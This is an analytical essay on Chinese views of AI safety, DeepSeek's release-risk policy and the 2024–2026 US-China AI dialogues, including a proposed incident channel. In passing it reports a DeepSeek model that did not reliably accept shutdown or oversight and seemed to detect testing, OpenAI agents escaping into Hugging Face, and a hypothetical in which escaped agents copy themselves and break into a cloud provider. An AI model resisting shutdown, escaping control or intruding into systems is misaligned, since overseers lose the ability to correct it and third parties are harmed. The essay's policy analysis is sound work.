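Zhang has since said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that governments should restrict such machines. He also thinks intelligence and obedience conflict, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to be intelligent. If he is right, better engineering can't make a very capable system fully obedient. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. That is a reason to discount his warnings a little, at least for anyone who discounts Anthropic's because the company profits from them.

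The computer scientist Andrew Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings about existential risk.

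Logogram doubts that these scientists are saying what foreigners want to hear, because most of the remarks it collected come from Chinese-language speeches and articles that nobody promoted abroad. It does think some experts, especially those whose interest is recent and thin, take up the subject to be seen among the world's farsighted thinkers. That motive doesn't fit Huang, who has written about the subject since 2015, or Zhou, whose laboratory researches it.

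### What Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie want to build

In August 2026 Xiao wrote that a consensus on AI safety was emerging in China. She cited Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), who she said had both emphasised long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Tang fits that description better than Liang did at the time.

Liang spoke to investors for nearly four hours in May 2026, and a transcript spread online in July. According to 李 and 温's *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (2026), an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed that the transcript was genuine. Huxiu, a Chinese business site that published the text, warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that speech-recognition software might have introduced errors. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) reported Liang's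 main points in English, including that DeepSeek would probably keep its best models open.

Liang's theme was "restraint" (克制), but he meant restraint in business. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, although it could charge more, and it didn't compete for consumers when its chatbot became popular in 2025. Liang thinks a company that tries to keep all the gains from AI will fail, and that sharing them makes DeepSeek more likely to achieve AGI.

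*梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), published by 凤凰网科技, lists the steps Liang expects on the way there as step-by-step reasoning, agents, continual learning, a "singularity" and finally robots. Liang said that once a model can keep learning, it can develop its next version by itself, which is very like the stage that Xue Lan wants people to avoid. The summaries that Huxiu and 凤凰网科技 printed with the transcript cover prices, chips and staff but not safety, which the business editors apparently didn't think their readers needed to know about. Liang may still have discussed safety at some point in such a long meeting, or Xiao may have had other remarks in mind.

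In a letter to Zhipu's staff on 11 July, *巨浪已来* ("The great wave has come"), Tang (2026) sets out four areas for heavy investment over two years: very long tasks, autonomous agents, AI that trains itself, and "extreme safety governance" (极致安全治理). He says he most wants to stress the last. He promises resources on the scale of ten billion, in an unstated currency, for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model when it makes a decision. He also says that research on aligning superintelligence with human aims must advance together with superintelligence itself.

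Tang's plan for AI that trains itself makes this much harder. He wants to let systems rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment, so that human engineers no longer limit how fast the systems evolve. He expects that AI will later learn what "I" means and eventually approach consciousness. Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophe if machines develop a "subjective consciousness", which Logogram takes to mean long-term goals and the ability to plan for them. Tang ends by telling his staff that "not reaching the top is failure" (不登顶，就是失败), and he names no test result that would make Zhipu stop.

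Tang also believes that openness makes AI safer, because many people can help to build and supervise it. His government may not agree. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, notes that the letter appeared shortly after Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. Tang's argument is strong for finding flaws, since outsiders can examine a model they can download, but weak for dangerous abilities discovered after release.

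### CnAISDA: a network with few resources of its own

Some of these scientists also wanted a Chinese institution to work on the problem. After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, several Chinese groups began competing to become the country's equivalent. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, describe rival bodies in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a national institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and that September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to the one CnAISDA now uses in Chinese.

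CnAISDA finally launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted the event. Singer and colleagues name Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng as notable figures in building it. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, but its members also include research bodies under the industry ministry.

Setting up a network let the government avoid choosing a winner among the competing groups without giving Chinese companies a new regulator. Canada, France and India had already built their institutes out of existing organisations. The China Center for Information Industry Development's membership is harder to explain because it has little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry among people who mostly care about safety.

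CnAISDA's founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also calls for national safety institutes to coordinate with one another as well as through the UN. This departs from Beijing's usual preference for the UN and makes CnAISDA a possible partner for American testers. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA held panels with foreign experts on the risks of AI agents and technical ways to verify an agreement.

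AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an essay from later in 2025, says CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The lack of a Chinese website suggests that CnAISDA was mainly addressing foreigners, unlike the scientists whose Chinese speeches Logogram collected. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed it mostly to get a place in international discussions, although they believe the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophe.

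### What companies have promised and what testers have found

The pledge that seventeen companies signed in December 2024 was very similar to the commitments that AI developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of a research academy under the industry ministry, organised the pledge. In July 2025 CnAISDA presented a slightly stronger version, with a little more on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it. AI Frontiers adds that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, while companies elsewhere had a mixed record.

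Testing has made more progress. When the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its risk framework in July 2025, it and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, also released an assessment of Chinese and foreign models. Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to dangers such as models deceiving people strategically or helping someone make biological weapons. The Shanghai team used Inspect, a testing program from Britain's AI safety institute. Using the same program makes it much easier for laboratories to compare results, which Xiao and Cai want them to do through technical exchanges.

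In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that says it took no money from DeepSeek, found that the company's newest model was safer than earlier versions but still did not reliably accept shutdown or oversight, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The group cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested.

DeepSeek released its own risk policy five weeks later. The company writes that advanced general-purpose models may already be showing the potential to cause "systemic" harm, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026). *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will test for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control.

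DeepSeek assesses a model separately for use on its own servers and for publication as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The safeguards on its servers aren't included with the weights, so DeepSeek tests models intended for publication without those safeguards. It then compares each model with others on the market.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
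|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best models that companies keep under their control | Extra analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the best models under companies' control | Proof of an ample margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, an internal record and approval by the committee |

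Comparing models in this way makes sense for misuse, because a criminal who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. It makes less sense for loss of control, since a model that resists shutdown is no safer when a rival has published a more dangerous one. The standard also loosens whenever another company publishes a stronger open model, so the least careful developer can weaken it for everyone. Fixed limits that Chinese and American companies both accepted would avoid this problem, so DeepSeek has a practical reason to want an international agreement.

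The three levels also govern what DeepSeek may publish, but they leave open what it may train. The Hugging Face incident showed that an AI system could get out of control inside a company that never releases it. Liu points out that OpenAI said in November it had paused some training to meet its safety standards. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and departments such as safety, law and product development. It invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Liu doubts that voluntary promises will always hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

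Even so, the policy is a substantial change for a company that skipped the 2025 commitments and whose founder told investors he planned to publish even his strongest models. DeepSeek still favours open models, but it now has a written procedure for deciding not to release one.

### How Chinese technology media present Western warnings

Engineers and ordinary readers don't necessarily share the views of famous scientists. For evidence of what a wider audience reads, Calvin Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four American essays about very powerful AI. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) records how the sources framed the essays, how many views the sources had, and what they left out.

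| Essay | Main subject | Chinese sources | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | Keeping American dominance through a state-led AI project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | How countries might deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | A Chinese-American race to superintelligence | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
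| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Amodei's account of AI's dangers and how to defend against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

Of the 61 sources, 85% reported the essays without taking a position on them. Duff found the coverage mostly serious and often sympathetic. A popular technology account on the messaging app WeChat called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although his essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. One user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner after the front of their car has gone over a cliff.

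Chinese editors often removed what the essays said about China. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between China and the United States, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. A financial news site translated nearly all of Amodei's text but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Party. Another translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Duff thinks individual editors probably made these changes themselves, since the originals are freely available in China and some sources did discuss the rivalry.

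The cuts make the friendly coverage harder to interpret, because many readers were introduced to Amodei as a scientist worried about humanity and did not learn that he also wanted to hold China back. The response to his September essay, which Chinese readers knew mainly for what it said about China, was much angrier.

Duff's figures measure exposure to the essays better than belief in their arguments. People can summarize an essay without agreeing with it, or open a page without finishing it. Duff also chose essays by prominent Western writers, which were more likely than most to attract attention, though state-affiliated outlets largely ignored them. Only a careful survey could show how many Chinese engineers expect AI to escape human control, or would accept a slowdown to prevent it. The figures better support Duff's more modest practical conclusion that Chinese participants who follow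 technology probably already know the basic Western arguments, so a meeting with them needn't begin by explaining what loss of control means.

### Are Chinese and Western concerns converging?

By 2025 some Western observers thought China and the United States had begun to worry about the same things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". AI Frontiers reports that Clark was struck by how closely the Shanghai laboratory's tests resembled British and American ones. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie argued more cautiously that official Chinese documents had begun to include existential risks under the broad heading of AI *anquan*.

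The China Media Project thinks this wrongly assumes that people who use the same word share the same purpose. To show what Chinese companies do in practice, it asked three of their chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's model suggested some, along with official initiatives. When the researchers asked about the democratisation of Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed. All three companies had signed the 2024 pledge or helped to draft the political testing standards.

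These answers show that the companies censor their models, as the law requires, but not whether they also fear losing control of AI. A company can train a chatbot to avoid discussing Taiwan and also test whether it resists shutdown. The research academy that organised the pledge runs tests for both kinds of risk, including content that China considers harmful to its image and advice on making dangerous chemicals, although Singer and colleagues say the quality of such tests is sometimes unclear.

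The China Media Project also notes that two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer contributed to the censorship standards. It sees this as a sign that the Party's meaning of "safety" comes first. Their involvement also means that people who understand catastrophic risk take part in writing China's standards. Their influence is easier to see in TC260's later frameworks, which cover self-improving and deceptive models.

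Its more difficult objection is that China could use better safety methods to strengthen censorship. Some Western safety researchers think AI could help authoritarian governments control what people know and believe, and they count this as a catastrophic risk in itself. Tang promises to write human ethics, social norms and China's laws into his models as basic principles. If alignment research makes models follow their principles more reliably, they will also follow censorship rules more reliably. Western laboratories that share alignment methods with Chinese ones can't easily prevent this. Sharing a test for whether a model resists shutdown or can help make a biological weapon is less risky, because such a test is little use to a censor.

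Sheehan and Singer don't claim that Beijing has given up political control, and the China Media Project agrees that scientists should discuss catastrophic risks. They differ mainly over how much the newer concerns matter in China. Lists of risks can't settle that, since a committee can easily add loss of control to a list. Testing rules are better evidence. Chinese companies must by law pass political tests before they launch a chatbot, while tests for loss of control have mostly been voluntary.

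DeepSeek's policy could provide better evidence. None of the four dangers it lists concerns the Party's values, and all four would be familiar to an American developer. Publishing strong models is central to DeepSeek's business and reputation. If its committee holds one back because it might escape control, the company will have acted against its own interests over a fear it shares with Western laboratories.

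## What the government talks of 2024 and 2026 show

DeepSeek has begun to limit itself, but only governments can make promises on behalf of their countries. American and Chinese officials or leaders discussed AI at six meetings between May 2024 and November 2026. Those meetings bear on two disputed questions: whether China gains anything by talking, and whether Beijing makes the talks conditional on relief from chip controls.

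### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Of the six meetings, only the one in Geneva on 14 May 2024 was about AI alone. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from all five bodies that matter most for AI policy. The two sides compared their approaches to AI risk but did not reach an agreement or set a date for another meeting.

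Each government then published a short, polite summary that included its own complaint and didn't mention the other's. The White House wrote that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote that its officials had protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI, and that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

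Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that countries should develop military AI prudently. The American and Chinese readouts are almost identical on this point, so diplomats had probably negotiated the text in advance. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a person involved in such decisions, so China got little new from Washington. China also gave up little, since there was no sign that it planned to let software launch missiles.

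### Beijing and New York, 2026

The Geneva group never met again. The next step came during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, when Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking", according to Domino Theory. He also described a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, presented the summit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Beijing confirmed the AI dialogue two days later. Its spokesperson talked about developing and governing AI but did not mention non-state actors.

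That was an agreement to hold talks, with no date or agenda. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. In July, five unnamed sources told Reuters that the talks would take place in September with Bessent leading the American side, but the two governments had still not settled who else would attend or what they would discuss (Quartz, 2026).

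On 20 September Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York. China Daily carried the Chinese readout in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The readout is almost entirely about trade and ends with one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues."

Bessent told reporters much more than the Chinese readout, which did not mention that the Americans had made a proposal. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports him saying that the two sides now had a dialogue and might meet again in about two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) adds that the aim was a shared understanding of the main AI risks, including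 agents that escape control.

Four days later a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry gave a little more detail. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) quotes him as saying that He and Bessent, as the lead officials, had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (在中美经贸磋商机制下). The qualification matters because the two governments had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) includes the qualification in the article but not in the part of the headline quoted here.

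Moving AI into the trade talks put a more senior official in charge of it for China. A department head had led the Chinese side in Geneva, and now Vice Premier He did. But he also negotiates tariffs, and the ministry that announces the AI talks also objects to American export controls. Combining these issues makes it easier for either side to trade a concession on AI for one on something else, but a serious dispute over tariffs could also end the AI talks.

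### Washington: one agreement, two texts

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the most definite result of the six meetings. The two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which found no major breakthroughs at the summit.

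*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, prints the two governments' versions of the AI agreement. They match almost clause by clause, with a few differences:

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
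| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The Chinese officials who wrote the State Council's text evidently didn't feel bound to use Trump's name for the technology. The disagreement over the name is mostly harmless, but the two governments could argue about whether a channel for "SI incidents" covers an ordinary program that malfunctions. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

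Chinese officials welcomed the result but treated the dialogue as secondary to the United Nations. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). He tied the talks to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", whereas the White House's May fact sheet included only fairness and reciprocity. Chinese diplomats often use "respect"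 when they want Washington to stop trying to hold China back.

### Shenzhen and after

On 10 November, Bessent set out American aims for the next round in prepared remarks at the National Committee on US-China Relations' anniversary dinner in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said he expected the governments to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Xie wanted cooperation to be the main theme of relations and quoted the saying that "the future is bright, the road is winding" (前途是光明的，道路是曲折的).

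Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, Ng reports. The next day Bessent called an agreement on military AI one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Only the first rule would clearly cover a drone choosing a target.

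Both versions go further than the nuclear statement from Lima, if the Chinese side understands them in the same way. In Xinhua's accounts, Xi asks for AI in general to stay under human control, and Bessent is the main source for the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

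It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue went beyond the leaders' meeting, since neither government appears to have published an account of a separate working session by early December. Trade talks have moved faster. A new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese commerce ministry said that a working group on agriculture would follow, according to Ng. Xi and Trump are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they already have import duties and the tariff truce to discuss.

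### How an incident channel would work

According to Lim and Kok, Sun Chenghao of CISS says an incident channel first needs designated contact points, a way of classifying incidents, and procedures for emergency communication. Sun thinks the two sides could then clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

A contact point is an office with a duty officer who can receive a message at any hour and knows which officials to alert. The officer uses incident classes to decide what to send. The governments might, for example, require an immediate alert when an AI system has escaped its developer's control and is active in the other country, a report within a day when it has escaped but has not reached the other country, and a monthly summary of smaller failures. The emergency message needs a fixed format, such as the one Qi Haotian proposed, so that nobody has to compose or translate a diplomatic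 letter during an emergency.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, published the closest thing to a public Chinese agenda for the talks. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in early October, called for an agreed definition of "major risk" and of serious loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. The rule on failure to report is surprisingly strict, since Beijing usually dislikes promises with penalties attached. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

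Suppose a group of AI agents escapes while an American company is testing them one Saturday night. By two in the morning in Washington, mid-afternoon in Hangzhou, the agents have copied themselves onto rented servers in Singapore and are breaking into a Hangzhou cloud company to get more computing power. The company's engineers see a skilful attack coming through servers that an American firm pays for, in a week when Washington has announced new chip controls. They will probably suspect American intelligence first.

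With a working channel, the next few hours might go like this:

1. The company tells the American government that it has lost control of the agents.
2. An American duty officer puts the incident in the most urgent class, because the agents have crossed a border and are still spreading.
3. The officer sends Beijing a standard message. It gives the time of the escape, the networks affected, the sender's confidence that this is a malfunction, technical signs by which engineers can recognise the agents, and the time of the next update.
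4. The Chinese duty officer passes the signs to technical staff, who compare them with the records in Hangzhou. If they match, the cloud company can block the agents.
5. Beijing replies with the addresses it has seen, which may help the American company find copies that it missed.
6. Both sides send updates until they agree that the incident is over, and keep a record of it.

Yuyuan Tantian cares about the last step because, without reports, nobody builds up cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

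A company's lawyers may want to delay reporting an incident. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious cyber incidents. A channel between the governments can only be as fast as company reporting in the slower country. Yuyuan Tantian also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, as suggesting that the state could try cooperation before the federal government does. A reporting rule suited to the channel would be a useful start.

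The American officer also has a reason to withhold details. The signs that identify the agents may reveal which software flaws they used, and American agencies may want to keep those flaws for themselves. If the signs matched the records in Hangzhou, the officer in Beijing would know that the agents were the ones described, but someone could still have sent them.

The reverse case is harder because it may be unclear whose model is involved. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent has said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about serious incidents involving "its" models. If a criminal in a third country downloads an open Chinese model, alters it and loses control of it in Ohio, it is unclear whether it still counts as China's model, and the company that made it may learn of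 the incident only from the news. American companies mostly run their best models on their own servers and can see what happens there, so a duty to warn about one's own models would fall more heavily on them.

On 17 November, EconoTimes noted, there was still no public word about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Phones that nobody answered

The two countries have had direct lines before, with poor results. Lim and Kok recall that after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call until a week later. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to get someone in Beijing to respond. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior official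 for Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room when the Americans used it. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

The silence is deliberate, not a result of bad equipment. Chinese officials rarely want to speak to a foreign government before their leaders have settled on a position, and in 1999 and 2023 silence was also a form of protest. Some Chinese strategists object to crisis channels on principle, because they think a reliable hotline makes it safer for American ships and planes to operate close to China. No one has yet prominently made a similar argument about AI, but someone could argue that an American company might take more chances with its AI agents if it knows Beijing will get a polite warning.

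An AI channel might not do better, even though the side whose system has failed has every reason to call. In 1999 the Americans were at fault and wanted to explain, but the Chinese leadership did not want to hear it. Written alerts have a better chance than telephone calls, because the receiver can read and use them without agreeing to talk. In September 2024 China gave the United States similar advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific. The Pentagon welcomed the notice, which came when the two governments were not holding arms control talks.

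Sun calls the AI channel potentially the first Chinese-American mechanism for managing an AI crisis, and says it requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel was easily achievable but that the question was whether anyone would use it effectively. He also noted that companies had no part in it, which is a serious omission because they would be the first to know of a crisis. The old hotlines suggest a simple way to test the channel. If the two governments exchanged a test message every week and an occasional report of a minor failure, each would soon know whether anyone was staffing the other end.

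### Do the talks depend on chips?

Beijing could use the talks to get relief from chip controls by refusing to meet until Washington eased them, cancelling meetings when Washington tightened them, or asking for relief during the meetings. We can learn something about the first two from the dates of the talks.

| American measure | Nearest meeting or agreement on AI | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
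| 17 October 2023: wider chip controls | San Francisco, 15 November 2023 | Agreed to AI talks |
| 14 May 2024: higher tariffs, including on semiconductors | Geneva, the same day | Attended and protested |
| 2 December 2024: controls on memory chips and chipmaking machines | Lima, 16 November 2024 | Banned exports of some minerals to the United States the next day |
| January 2026: limited sales of H200 chips approved | Beijing, May 2026 | Agreed to a new dialogue |
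| 12 June 2026: foreigners lose access to Anthropic's best models | New York, 20 September 2026 | Attended |
| 8 September 2026: distillation charges against six Chinese companies | New York, 20 September 2026 | Called the charges groundless and attended |
| 16 November 2026: further chip limits | Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Hosted the meeting |

The last two rows are the best evidence. He Lifeng met Bessent 12 days after the distillation charges. In November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department restricted, among other things, the chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. Both meetings went ahead, although they gave Beijing very good opportunities to show that it would call off talks in response to controls.

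A sceptic could point out that Washington loosened its control on the H200 chip in January 2026, four months before China agreed to talk. Domino Theory notes that the Trump administration had not agreed to release more advanced designs, so Beijing may have hoped for more. But if Washington offered the H200 in return for talks, China has made little use of it. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders", which he put down to China's efforts to build its own chips. He has an interest in saying that Washington gave away nothing valuable, though weak demand would also fit Beijing's policy of self-reliance.

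China has used rare earths, the metals that motors, weapons and chipmaking machines need, to bargain over export controls. In the autumn of 2025, Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it, and China announced sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met that October, each side suspended its new rule for a year. Rare earths are a more valuable bargaining chip than a dialogue on AI safety because American factories can't run for long without them.

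Beijing is willing to suspend talks on a dangerous technology. On 17 July 2024 the foreign ministry announced that it was halting consultations on arms control and non-proliferation because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round, in November 2023. So Beijing is choosing to keep meeting about AI after each new restriction. Chinese leaders say they can't compromise on Taiwan, and they don't seem to treat chips the same way.

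Weeks after that suspension, in late August 2024, Wang Yi met Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, in Beijing, and the Chinese readout mentioned plans for a second round of the AI dialogue "in due course" (适时). A government using AI talks as leverage would have had no reason to offer another round then. But the second round never took place, and 28 months passed between Geneva and New York.

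Chip controls may explain part of that gap. The United States tightened them in December 2024 and again in 2025, and Chinese officials had complained about them in Geneva. Other explanations are at least as good. Biden's officials had only a few months left, Trump's took office with little interest in AI safety, and by April 2025 the two countries were charging each other tariffs of more than 100%. The talks resumed once the trade truce had held for a while and both governments had seen what the newest models could do. The public record isn't enough to separate these causes, and a private demand for chips would not appear in a readout.

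American experts have debated the same question from Washington's side, and Domino Theory collected three of their views in May. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks Beijing sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions. He would pair a narrow dialogue with tighter controls. So far events have supported his policy more than his diagnosis, since Washington has tightened the controls and China has kept coming to the talks. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Paul Triolo warns that presenting Chinese progress as theft will make technical dialogue harder. That could be true even if no meeting is cancelled, because officials can attend and say nothing useful.

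All of this evidence comes from talks that required very little of China. It has agreed to meet, to set up a channel and to keep people in charge of weapons, none of which slows a Chinese laboratory. A limit on training or on publishing open models would be a real sacrifice. If Washington asked for one, the Chinese government, which had never demanded anything in return for talking, might ask for chips. Bessent may have been thinking of this when he told CNBC in May that the two sides would not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead as the United States is now.

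### What China has gained

China's clearest gain is in status. An American treasury secretary calls it one of two AI superpowers, and its leader appears beside the American president as the other person responsible for the technology. This recognition matters to a government that has complained for years of being shut out, but it is awkward because China also tells developing countries that it doesn't want a club of two. Guo's answer about the United Nations looks like an attempt to keep the status without seeming to endorse such a club.

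The incident channel, which so far exists only as a line in two documents, could be worth more, and China may need it more than the United States does. As long as American companies have the most capable models, the most dangerous escapes are likely to start with them. If the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had no agreed way to ask what was happening. A warning from Washington would have saved hours, and the US government is best placed to get answers from OpenAI.

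Exchanges on testing would also help Chinese laboratories, particularly if American evaluators shared methods they have spent more time and money developing. So far, such exchanges are only something Bessent expects. Chinese texts on the September agreement mention risks and benefits but not testing before release.

China has gained nothing on chips from these talks, and no easier access to American models. Someone who judges the talks by their effect on the technology gap can fairly call them useless.

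China has also given up little, so the complaint that it gains nothing is less damaging than it sounds. Beijing has taken on no inspections or limits and has accepted no American tests of its companies. Careful Chinese observers worry mainly about losing the initiative. The United States proposed the notification system, and Bessent has described each round before and after it happened, while Chinese officials have offered a sentence or two. The essay on the CISS website warned that a side that doesn't publish an agenda leaves the other to write it. Yuyuan Tantian's list was a first step toward publishing a Chinese one.

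### How Chinese commentators judge the results

Yuyuan Tantian concluded after the Washington summit that the chances of cooperation were better than a few months earlier. It had spoken to a former OpenAI engineer, participants in Track 2 talks and organisations that act as go-betweens for the two countries. It said that the policy window was open and both sides were willing, so the important question was how to cooperate. The account is close to the state, and no state outlet was likely to call Xi's visit a failure. But it also warned that the channel must not remain a verbal agreement, which was more than officials had said in public.

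In its favourable review of the May summit, the Fudan centre CGAIG also called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published on 12 November in response to Bessent's remarks, states most plainly the complaint that Washington talks to China while suppressing it. It accuses the United States of contradicting its words with its deeds (言行矛盾) by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. It also tells Washington not to politicise technical questions or form rival camps. Four days later, the Commerce Department announced the new limits.

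The facts support this complaint. In the interview where Bessent announced the agreement on military AI, he also said that American laboratories must stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He sees no contradiction, and told CNBC that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He is right about that promise, but the argument is less convincing for exchanges on testing, where a Chinese laboratory would be telling a competitor's government what its models can do.

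Even so, the editorial's title translates as "China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI help to manage risks". The editorial uses the chip controls to question Washington's sincerity, but it clearly favours talking. It calls for cooperation to come first, competition to have limits and both sides to keep their differences under control.

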